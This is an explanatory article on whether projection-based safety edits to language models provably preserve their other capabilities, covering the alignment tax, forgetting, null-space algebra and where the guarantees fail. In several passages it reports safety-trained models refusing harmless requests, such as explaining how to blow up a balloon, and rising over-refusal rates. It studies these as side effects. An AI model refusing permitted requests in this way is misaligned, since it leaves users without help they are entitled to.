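# Can safety edits provably leave a model's other capabilities untouched?

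## Safety edits, side effects and the linear algebra behind projection

A safety edit is a change a developer makes to a trained language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the model behaves more safely. The developer usually wants the model to stop answering one kind of request, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and otherwise stay the same. But the model uses the same weights for every request, so edits tend to affect its other behavior too. One family of methods tries to prevent this by projection, which removes the part of each weight change that would act on a chosen set of ordinary inputs. Some of the researchers behind these methods say they can prove that the model's other capabilities survive.

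Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples in which a stock refusal came before an explanation. The resulting model complied with about 2% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts, but with only 39% and 41% of the requests in two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and declined. Deleting the stock refusal from the training examples and keeping the explanation raised compliance with the harmless requests to 71% and 60%, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose to 6% on the other. The size of the side effect therefore depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the safety examples.

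Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are two of the four kinds of safety edit. Fine-tuning, which Kim and Kim used, continues the model's training on example responses until it produces similar ones. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For example, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to score whether the reasoning checks for harmful intent, whether anything in the response is malicious, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful.

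A closed-form edit replaces gradual training with a formula for the weight change. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) calculates, in one step, a change that makes a model process harmful prompts in less common languages more like harmful prompts in English. The calculation includes a penalty for changing how the model processes harmless prompts. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the smallest weight change that ties a model's tendency to answer to its internal judgement of whether the request is harmless. It applies the formula repeatedly and reports a 4.08% loss of general usefulness across 12 models.

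Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, such as how to exploit a software flaw, often by training the model to get worse at predicting the relevant texts. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn small sets of Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions then fell 9.3 percentage points for the target passages, 3.6 points for other passages about the same subject and 2.9 points for unrelated subjects. The unrelated loss was nearly a third of the intended one, but these figures come from gradient ascent, the most aggressive of the three unlearning methods the researchers tried.

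### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the general ability a model loses in safety training. To measure it, researchers score the model on a set of general tasks before and after the edit and subtract the second score from the first. Sun and colleagues count the tax as zero if the score rises.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, on a dataset of short, fixed reasoning followed by refusals. Its average score on three safety benchmarks rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to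 10.2%.

Other edits reduce capability much less. After training on STAR-1, a safety dataset with more careful reasoning, the same model had an average reasoning accuracy of 40.7%, a loss of 17 points. Sun and colleagues tested STAR-1 on a different 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where safety rose from 44.0 to 82.8 and general ability fell from 65.5 to 61.5, a loss of only 4 points. The two groups used different models and benchmarks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they make it hard to assign a single capability loss to a dataset. In the second experiment, the share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose from 4.7% to 35%, which the average did not reflect.

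*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax by saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. That claim looks too strong. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, a reinforcement learning method called TARS raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's safety score from 31.0 to 78.2, while its general score went from 45.9 to 46.0.

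### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose the ability to do earlier tasks when they learn a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it accounts for at least part of the alignment tax. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. The researchers taught a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Learning one fact does not require forgetting another. The researchers attribute the damage to shared weights, since an update that stores a new fact also changes weights that old knowledge depends on.

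*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example of the same thing in a tiny model. The researchers trained it on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1,000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

Researchers in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies training on tasks in sequence, met this difficulty long before anyone made a safety edit. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the core problem. The goal is to find weights that do well on every task so far, but the learner has little or no access to data from the earlier tasks, so it cannot compute how badly an update hurts performance on them. It has to be stable enough to keep old knowledge and plastic enough to acquire new knowledge, and these goals conflict. A safety edit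 is in effect one more task at the end of a long sequence. The developer has the finished model and some safety examples, but the original training data may be enormous, proprietary or unavailable.

The two most relevant remedies from continual learning are replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training, and methods such as projection, which restrict the directions in which the weights may move. Marek and colleagues used replay with practice examples that the models generated themselves, and this nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models that had already used up almost all their capacity. But a developer has to test the model afterwards to find out whether replay worked. Projection is attractive because the algebra seems to show in advance that the old capabilities will be preserved.

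Interference between updates probably does not explain all of the tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *SAVeR²*) bases its projection method on the analogy with forgetting, but it also lists other possible causes, including poorly chosen data, badly specified objectives and miscalibrated refusals. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that data matters. They had s1.1-7B rephrase the safety examples in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the result without constraining the weights. Average reasoning accuracy was 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and safety was 96.3%. Rephrasing may work by shrinking the harmful part of the update, so the result does not rule out interference, but it does show that a developer can avoid much of the tax without projection.

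### Layers, directions and projection

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers as a list of numbers. The list that enters a layer is called the activation, x. The layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W, to give an output y = Wx. Real layers contain several such matrices with other operations between them, and projection treats each matrix separately. Each entry of the activation multiplies one column of W (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*). Most activations in the model that Lin and colleagues trained have 2,048 entries, but three are enough for an example.

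For example, let W have rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). Before the edit, the developer runs some ordinary examples, called the preservation set, through the model and records their activations. If these are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), the layer's outputs are (2, 3) and (2, −3).

The span of the two activations is the set of all vectors made by scaling them and adding the results. Here it is every vector whose third entry is zero, like the floor of a room. The span of the recorded activations at a layer is called the preserved subspace, and its rank is the number of independent directions it contains, here two. Recording (4, 0, 0) as well would not raise the rank, because that vector is the sum of the other two. A thousand more activations on the floor would not raise it either.

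Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. The vertical direction (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to everything on the floor. The directions orthogonal to the preserved subspace form the null space. Its dimension is the number of entries in the activation minus the rank, which here is 3 − 2 = 1.

An edit confined to the null space does not change the outputs for the recorded activations. For example, changing the third column of W from (2, 1) to (5, −4) leaves both recorded outputs exactly the same, because both activations have a third coordinate of zero. The edit does change the output for any activation whose third coordinate is not zero. For (2, 1, 1), the output moves from (4, 4) to (7, −1).

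In a real model, the recorded activations rarely leave a spare column to edit, but projection works without one. Consider a layer with two inputs whose recorded activations are all multiples of (3, 4), so that the null space consists of all multiples of (−4, 3). Suppose safety training would change one row of W by (1, 0), which would shift the output for (3, 4) by 3. Projection splits this change into (0.36, 0.48), which lies along the preserved direction, and (0.64, −0.48), which lies in the null space, and keeps only the second part. Its effect on (3, 4) is 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. Both weights in the row still change, but their effects cancel on the preserved activations. The projector, P, is the matrix that applies this operation to every row of an update. The drawback is that the remaining change is a fifth shorter than the original.

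To find the null space from many thousands of recorded tokens, researchers make the activations the columns of a matrix K and multiply K by its transpose. This gives the activation covariance (strictly the uncentred covariance, because they don't subtract the average first). It has one row and one column for each entry of the activation, however many tokens they recorded. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared lengths of the recorded activations' projections onto that direction. For the two activations on the floor, the eigenvalues are 8, 2 and 0. The vertical direction has eigenvalue 0, so it is in the null space.

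Adding a third recorded activation, (0, 0, 0.1), makes the last eigenvalue 0.01 and the rank three, so strictly there is no null space left. Two directions still carry 99.9% of the total, so the effective rank is two. Treating the vertical direction as null anyway gives an approximate null space. The same choice arises with real models. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observe that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, and they count as null every direction whose eigenvalue falls below a small cut-off.

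### The claim and its premises

The same paper makes the claim most strongly. Niu and colleagues, who project reinforcement learning updates in this way, write that they "theoretically prove" that their method preserves the model's original core capabilities. Others in the field claim less. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, for example, offers a guarantee only for small steps and disclaims a global one.

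What the algebra delivers directly is a fact about one layer and the activations that someone recorded there. A capability such as doing arithmetic or writing code involves many layers and an unlimited supply of inputs that nobody recorded. To get from the fact to the claim, one needs at least four premises:

- The directions left over after protecting the preserved activations form a true null space, or one close enough that the errors do not matter.
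- A safety edit that works can fit inside those directions.
- The preserved examples represent the capability, so that its activations lie in the preserved subspace.
- The inputs and weights that the model has later resemble those from which the developer built the projector.

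## What it can mean for capabilities to be left untouched

A developer who promises that an edit leaves the rest of a model alone could mean at least five different things.

- A list guarantee covers a finite set of inputs, such as 1,000 test prompts. The edited model gives exactly the same outputs on them as the original.
- A subspace guarantee covers every input whose activations lie in the preserved subspace at each edited layer, including inputs that nobody recorded. The outputs are again identical.
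- A first-order guarantee concerns the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the correct text in some reference data. The slope of the loss in the direction of the edit is zero, so a very small edit barely changes it.
- An average guarantee puts a limit on the average loss, or the error rate, over a stated distribution of inputs.
- Retention means that the model still has an ability and still uses it wherever users call for it.

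The list runs roughly from narrow to broad, and users mostly care about retention. None of the five implies the next.

### Why each step fails

At a single linear layer, a guarantee for a list of activations extends to the subspace they span, because if the layer's outputs for two activations stay the same, so do its outputs for any linear combination of them. The guarantee does not extend this way if it covers only the model's final answers. Suppose a layer has one row of weights, (1, 0, 2), and the model answers yes when the output is positive. The activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) both give 2. Changing the row to (1, 1.5, 2) gives 3.5 and 0.5, so both answers are still yes. But the output for (1, −1, 0), which lies in the span of the other two, falls from 1 to −0.5, and that answer becomes no. A developer who only compares answers before and after an edit therefore has a guarantee only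 for the inputs on the list.

Inside the preserved subspace, the outputs are identical, so the loss does not change at all, which is stronger than a first-order guarantee. But the reference data may contain activations outside the subspace. In the earlier example, an edit that preserved the whole floor still changed the output for (2, 1, 1), and the slope of the loss need not be zero there.

A first-order guarantee does not limit the average loss, because it ignores curvature. Suppose the loss is w², where w is a single weight that currently equals 0. The slope is zero, so to first order no edit changes the loss. In fact, moving w to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, and moving it to 3 adds 9.

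Finally, an average can hide the loss of a whole ability. If 2% of the questions in a distribution need long division, a model that loses only that ability scores at most 2 percentage points lower, so it would pass a test that allows a 3-point drop.

The reverse implications also fail. A model can keep all its arithmetic ability but word its answers differently, which breaks a list guarantee. Requiring identical output is stricter than necessary to preserve a capability on the inputs the guarantee covers, and it doesn't protect the capability on other inputs.

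### When the score stays level and the answers change

Gains and losses cancel in a benchmark score. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as 100(G − L)/N percentage points when G wrong answers become right and L right answers become wrong on a test of N questions. Fifty gains and fifty losses leave the score the same as if no answers had changed, so nobody can work out the number of losses from the scores before and after an edit.

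*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how often this happens when developers compress a model to save memory, another change they hope will leave its abilities alone. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on some task, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the first version and 8.54% only by the second.

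Compression is not a safety edit, but further training also changes which questions a model answers correctly. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models solved up to 25% of a benchmark's questions at some point during training but got them wrong at the end.

How much this matters depends on what the questions test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also warn that some changes are due to chance. If two models answered yes-or-no questions at random, 25% of the answers would go from right to wrong, which would appear to be forgetting. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) acknowledges that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely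 matches the model's real use. In its experiments, though, compressed models with many changed answers did worse in conversations of several turns, even when their benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

A guarantee about the average permits all of this reshuffling, and no one can test it without first specifying how large a difference is acceptable. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a limit set in advance. Certifying that the two compressed models above were within 2 points of each other would take about 2,730 problems, even if their true accuracies were equal. Safety papers that report "no loss" on a few hundred questions face the same difficulty.

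### When one token changes

A model generates one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. If two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny numerical change can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most probable token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, produced different outputs. More precise arithmetic makes such differences much rarer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to MATH500 problems diverged between computing configurations in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit one.

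These models had not been edited, and nobody would say that changing the number format removed their mathematical ability, so requiring identical text is too strict a test of whether a capability survives. But the same experiments also reveal a problem with guarantees that hold only approximately. A small error in one layer's output can lead to a completely different answer, and once a token changes, the model continues from text that may not appear in the preservation set. The average loss can miss this because developers usually compute it by giving the model the correct preceding text instead of its own output.

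### When the model can but won't

The model that Kim and Kim trained to be safe refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, though it presumably could still have explained it. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model can do under ideal prompting from what it does by default, including whether it answers or refuses. They fine-tuned several families of models on a mixture of legal and general instructions. Compared with the original models, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in the Llama models and 11.3% in the Gemma models. Compliance with requests that left out some information fell by 17.5% and 54.9% respectively, as the models refused more often.

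Retention fails here, since an ability that the model refuses to use doesn't help the user, but the skill may still be there. Harmon and colleagues similarly point out that a wrong answer can mean the model no longer retrieves information it still stores. Whether a skill is lost or only unused affects the remedy. Thede and colleagues found that a later round of training on preferred and rejected responses partly reversed the damage, most notably in default behavior. The distinction also affects the choice of test, because a multiple-choice test that only compares the probabilities of four letters cannot detect a refusal.

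### When the answer is supposed to change

In the cases so far, the developer wanted the answer to stay as good as before. For some chemistry questions, it is less clear whether the answer should change. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) uses bleach to show why "dangerous chemical knowledge" is difficult to define, because bleach seems benign but becomes hazardous when misused or combined with the wrong thing. A question about what bleach reacts with tests ordinary chemistry, and the answer helps people clean a bathroom safely. The same answer could also help someone make a toxic gas. The question belongs to the capability the developer wants to keep, and it may also belong to the behavior the edit is meant to change.

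Projection cannot resolve this conflict. If the question's activations lie in the preserved subspace, an exactly projected edit provably cannot change the answer, and so cannot make it safer. If the developer leaves such questions out of the preservation set, the guarantee may no longer cover that part of chemistry. Ronchetti (2026) explains in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that the conflict is hard to avoid because harmless and hazardous requests in the same field share vocabulary and syntax and differ mainly in purpose. Their activations therefore lie close together, especially in the early and middle layers.

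A side effect is a change the developer did not ask for. To tell side effects from intended effects, the developer has to write down before the edit which requests should get a new answer and what that answer should be like. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) specifies this by molecule. Its 282 targets range from benign compounds to chemical-warfare agents, and a model should help with the benign ones and refuse the others. Refusing to help with a benign compound is therefore a side effect, while a refusal is intended if the target is a nerve agent. A test that did not separate the two would count both as lost chemistry capability.

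Sorting by molecule works less well when the danger depends on the level of detail or on the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) notes that a model can safely answer some requests in outline but not in full, so the intended effect there is a vaguer answer to the same question. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that harm also depends on who receives the output and what they do with it, which a change to the weights cannot control. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that harmful capabilities can emerge from combinations of useful knowledge, so listing dangerous facts is not enough either.

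The same result can be a success under one specification and a failure under another. If a model knows how to make a poison but reliably refuses to explain it, refusal training has succeeded, but unlearning has failed because it was supposed to remove the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model on both hazardous answers and refusals to the same questions, so that it keeps the knowledge and learns when to withhold it.

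### What five papers promise

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses projection to correct facts in a model without disturbing others. The researchers say they prove that the edited model's output "remains unchanged when queried about the preserved knowledge". Their equations give a subspace guarantee, which is only approximate in practice because the method treats small eigenvalues as zero. "Preserved knowledge" could mean the 100,000 Wikipedia facts that supplied the recorded activations, or everything else the model knew. The proof covers the first, and the researchers say they use a sample because the full extent of a model's knowledge is hardly accessible. Later they write that projection also "protects the general capability learned from this knowledge's corpus", which is a claim of retention. They support it with scores on six language tasks after 3,000 edits, which are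 useful evidence about average performance but not part of the proof.

Niu and colleagues use the same algebra in their method, NSPO, but claim to have proved that it preserves "core capabilities". They derive that each projected layer gives the same outputs for the recorded activations. They then conclude that the update "does not degrade the LLM's general capabilities", without arguing that the recorded activations cover those capabilities. Their initial goal was different: to keep general performance from falling by more than a small tolerance. That would be an average guarantee, and they do not derive one. They report "almost no performance degradation" in their experiments, with drops of up to 2.67%. This is a good result for a safety method, but a literal proof of retention would rule out any drop.

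Ronchetti's wording also becomes broader between the abstract and a diagram caption. The abstract's guarantee of zero perturbation "along the spanned calibration subspace" is accurate. The caption says "zero perturbation of benign activations", which is true only of activations that lie entirely inside that subspace. Under Ronchetti's bound, up to 5% of the average squared length of the recorded activations can fall outside it at the main setting.

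*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents OGPSA, a method with a first-order guarantee about the losses on a few reference datasets. Sun and colleagues write that this "should not be read as a global guarantee" for every later measure of capability. Even to first order, the method protects only the average loss on each dataset, so some examples can get worse while others get better.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) want updated models to "continue to satisfy required performance specifications", but not necessarily to give the same outputs. They define this as an expected loss of at most δ over a stated distribution, whatever data the update came from. In their experiments the loss is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 would mean at least 90% accuracy. They estimate the expected loss from a finite sample, so the guarantee has a stated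 probability of failure and requires the sample to be drawn independently from that same distribution. "Safe" in the title means meeting the chosen specification, which may be only accuracy on an earlier task. The guarantee is about average loss, and it is the only one of these results that limits how badly the updated model can score.

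## Why a projected update cannot change the preserved inputs

The exact part of the guarantees in *AlphaEdit* and NSPO follows from a few lines of algebra. Continual learning researchers were using the same algebra by 2018 to teach image classifiers one task after another. It holds for weight changes of any size, but only under several conditions that are easy to miss when training a real model.

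### The proof for one layer

As before, the columns of K are the activations that the developer recorded at one layer. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the preserved subspace, which is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The eigenvectors of the activation covariance with non-zero eigenvalues can serve as this basis. Multiplying a vector by UUᵀ gives its component inside the preserved subspace, so the projector that removes this component is P = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

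Every column k of K lies inside the preserved subspace already, so UUᵀk = k and Pk = k − k = 0. This is true of each column, so PK = 0. Now suppose training proposes a weight change ΔW and the developer applies ΔWP instead. The layer's outputs for the preserved activations become

(W + ΔWP)K = WK + ΔW(PK) = WK,

which is what they were before.

The proof holds for a ΔW of any size and from any source, whether fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a closed-form formula. The result also covers the rest of the preserved subspace, because ΔWPKc = 0 for any list of coefficients c. ΔWP is also the closest change to ΔW, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries, among all those that leave these outputs the same.

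For example, let the preserved activations be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then UUᵀ keeps only the first two entries of a vector, and P keeps only the third. Suppose a training step would change one row of W by (0.5, −0.3, 0.8). Without projection, the output for the first activation would change by 0.5 and the output for the second by −0.3. The projected change is (0, 0, 0.8), which leaves both outputs the same. It also leaves the output for (2, −5, 0) the same, whereas the original change would have moved it by 2.5. This third activation was never recorded, but it lies in the span of the two preserved ones.

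### From one layer to the final output

An edit usually changes several layers at once. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the single-layer result to a whole network by induction. For a preserved input, the first edited layer receives the same activation as before, because nothing earlier in the network has changed. By the single-layer result, it then gives the same output. The operations between this layer and the next edited one are fixed, so the second edited layer also receives the same activation as before. The same argument applies to each later edited layer, so the final output is unchanged.

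A second induction covers the steps of training. After one projected step, the preserved inputs still produce their original activations at every layer, so the K and P that the developer computed before training are still correct for those inputs. The same argument then applies to each later step. The developer can therefore compute P once and use it for thousands of steps.

Wang and colleagues wrote their proof for image classifiers. Language models also use attention, which lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes each token. Attention layers multiply each token's activation by weight matrices to compute three vectors, called the query, key and value. If these vectors stay the same for every token in a text, attention gives the same result, so the induction still works.

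But this holds only if the developer records activations at every token position. If they record only the last token of each prompt, an edit can change the keys and values of earlier tokens, and attention passes the change on to the last one. Preserving the activations at every prompt token preserves the choice of the first answer token, but the second also depends on the activations at the first. To protect a whole answer, the developer has to run the prompt and answer through the model together and record the activations for both.

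The guarantee extends from the recorded activations to their span, but this protects fewer inputs in a deep network than in a single layer. Suppose a network takes one number, x, its first layer outputs x and −x, and the network then replaces any negative number with zero, as many real networks do. If the developer preserves the input x = 1, the preserved activation at the second layer is (1, 0). The input x = −1 is a multiple of the preserved input, so it lies in the preserved subspace at the first layer. But its activation at the second layer is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the preserved one, so a projected edit there can change its output by any amount. An unrecorded input is guaranteed to be unaffected only if its activations lie in the preserved subspace at every edited layer and every token position.

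### Why gradients lie in the span of the inputs

Projection also has a simple interpretation in terms of training examples. The gradient is the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and plain gradient descent changes the weights by a small multiple of it, in the downhill direction. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, work it out for a layer with activation x, target y and loss ½‖Wx − y‖². The gradient is

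(Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ,

where δ is the vector of errors in the layer's outputs. Each row of this matrix is the activation x multiplied by one of the errors. Other losses, and layers deep inside a network, change how one calculates δ but not the form of the product. A batch of examples adds up one such product for each example, or for each token in a language model, so every row of the total is a combination of the activations in the batch.

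For example, suppose a row of weights is (1, 0, 2), the activation is (2, 1, 0) and the target is 5. The output is 2, so the error is −3 and the gradient is (−6, −3, 0). A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the row by (0.6, 0.3, 0). This changes the output for an older activation (1, 1, 0) by 0.9, but doesn't change the output for (1, −2, 0), because that activation is perpendicular to the new one. In general, forgetting happens in a single layer because a step changes each old output in proportion to the dot product of the old and new activations, which is the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise.

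Projecting the gradient gives δxᵀP, which equals δ(Px)ᵀ, so the weights change as if the new example's activation consisted only of its component outside the preserved subspace. If the whole activation lies inside that subspace, the projected gradient is zero and the layer learns nothing from the example. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) notes that methods of this kind struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

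### What breaks the guarantee

The proof covers only changes to weight matrices that multiply activations. Many layers also add a bias, a learned number that does not depend on the activation, to each output. If training raises a bias by 0.1, that output rises by 0.1 for every input, including the preserved ones. To prevent this, a developer can freeze the biases, or treat each one as a weight on an extra activation entry that always equals 1 and include that entry in the projection. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases.

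Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size and then multiply each entry by a learned number. Training that number changes the next layer's input, so the induction fails at that layer. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, also keeps running averages of its inputs, and these averages can drift with new data even if the learned numbers stay fixed. Saha and colleagues learned the normalisation parameters on the first task and reused them for all the others. Wang and colleagues kept training theirs but penalised changes to them. The penalty limits the changes but does not prevent them, so their theorem does not strictly apply to the networks in their experiments.

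Language models also have an embedding table, which turns each token into its first activation. If an edit changes the entry for a token that occurs in the preserved texts, the induction fails at its first step.

Weight decay also commonly changes the preserved outputs. It shrinks all the weights by a tiny fraction at every training step to keep them from growing too large. The shrinkage is a multiple of W, so it affects the outputs for preserved activations too. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink a layer's preserved outputs by about 0.1%. The simplest remedy is to switch weight decay off, as Hess and colleagues did in their experiments. A developer who wants some decay can apply it only to the difference between the current and original weights, since that difference already lies in the null space.

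Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding the edited weights to that format adds a small error that need not lie in the null space.

### When the optimiser undoes the projection

The order of operations also matters. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which compute each weight's step by dividing a running average of its gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore get larger steps relative to their gradients.

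This rescaling can move a projected gradient out of the null space. Suppose the preserved activation is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1). Its effect on the preserved output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. On Adam's first step, each running average contains only the current gradient, so the division leaves little more than the sign of each entry. The step direction becomes (1, −1), and its effect on the preserved output is 1 − 2 = −1. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier example with (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) because the protected directions there line up with individual weights, so rescaling (0, 0, 0.8) entry by entry can only give another multiple of (0, 0, 1).

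*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the same effect for a different constraint, a limit on the size of a compressed model. The part of the step that violates the constraint is at most proportional to how unevenly Adam scales the weights. If Adam scaled them all equally, that part would be zero.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure the problem in a safety setting. Its method trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests while projecting the updates away from a subspace associated with refusal. The measure is the ratio of the length of the rescaled update's component inside this protected subspace to the length of the whole rescaled update. In the example above, the ratio is about 0.32, although projection was supposed to make it zero. The paper compares this ratio with the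 ratio for an unprojected update to show how much protection remains after rescaling.

Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, does not cause this problem, because a sum of vectors in the null space stays in the null space. Plain gradient descent with momentum can therefore safely use projected gradients, as long as the projector stays the same.

There are two straightforward ways to use Adam safely. Wang and colleagues let Adam compute its step from the ordinary gradient and then project that step. The other way is to restrict the optimiser to the null space from the start. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) builds each layer's update from a frozen basis of directions in which earlier inputs have little energy, and trains only a second matrix that combines them. The update remains a combination of the frozen directions whatever Adam does to the second matrix.

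### Orthogonal Weights Modification

The earliest of the continual learning methods described here is Orthogonal Weights Modification, or OWM, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*. Their projector is

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where the columns of A are the inputs that a layer received in earlier tasks. If α is zero and the columns are independent, this is the same as I − UUᵀ. Zeng and colleagues add a small positive α because the matrix inversion is otherwise numerically unstable.

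The α makes the protection inexact. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is λ, a fraction α/(λ + α) of the proposed change gets through. With α = 0.1, that is about 1% where λ is 10 and half where λ is 0.1. The method therefore protects directions that earlier inputs used heavily better than those they rarely used.

OWM also builds its projector from the average input of each training batch, so that it can update P step by step without storing old data. An average can miss directions that the individual inputs cover. For example, the average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0). A weight change of (1, −1, 0) leaves the output for this average unchanged but shifts the outputs for the two original inputs by 1 and −1. With many batches, the averages differ and cover more of the space, but the theorem still applies only to their span.

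Zeng and colleagues used projected updates to teach a classifier the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one category at a time. Its final accuracy was 75.24%. A classifier that learned the categories in sequence without projection reached 4.27%, and one that learned them all together reached 78.31%. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, the corresponding figures were 93.46%, 35.86% and 97.46%.

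These experiments are an easy case for the theory because OWM trained only a classifier, whose inputs came from a fixed network that had already learned to turn images into useful features. Those inputs could not shift during training. *AlphaEdit* and NSPO have to protect activations inside a much deeper network. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) also reports an issue in OWM's derivation and a revised method with significantly higher accuracy.

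### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha and colleagues replaced OWM's running calculation with one that happens once, at the end of each task. A related method, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, stores old gradients instead of activations, and its protection holds only for small steps. Gradient Projection Memory, or GPM, works as follows:

1. Train the network on the first task without any restriction.
2. Run a small random sample of that task's examples through the network (100 to 300 in the experiments) and collect the activations at each layer as the columns of a matrix.
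3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the activations' total squared length, or energy, they carry.
4. Keep the fewest top directions whose combined energy reaches a chosen threshold, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
5. While training on the next task, replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.
6. After that task, collect its activations, remove the part that M already covers, and add just enough new directions to M to reach the threshold again.

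Suppose four directions carry 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the energy. A threshold of 0.97 keeps the first two, and a threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three. Saha and colleagues used thresholds between 0.95 and 1. A threshold below 1 can leave some of the sampled activations' energy unprotected, so PK = 0 holds only approximately. Saha and colleagues call the resulting change in a layer's output, ΔWx, the interference activation. When they raised the threshold, the interference activations clustered more tightly around zero and the network forgot less, as expected from the algebra.

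In other respects, GPM's experiments follow the theorem closely. Saha and colleagues left out biases, fixed the normalisation parameters, and used plain gradient descent, which does not rescale individual weights.

### Adam-NSCL

Wang and colleagues published Adam-NSCL the same year. The method keeps the activation covariance of each layer and adds to it after every task, without the kind of approximation error that α causes in OWM.

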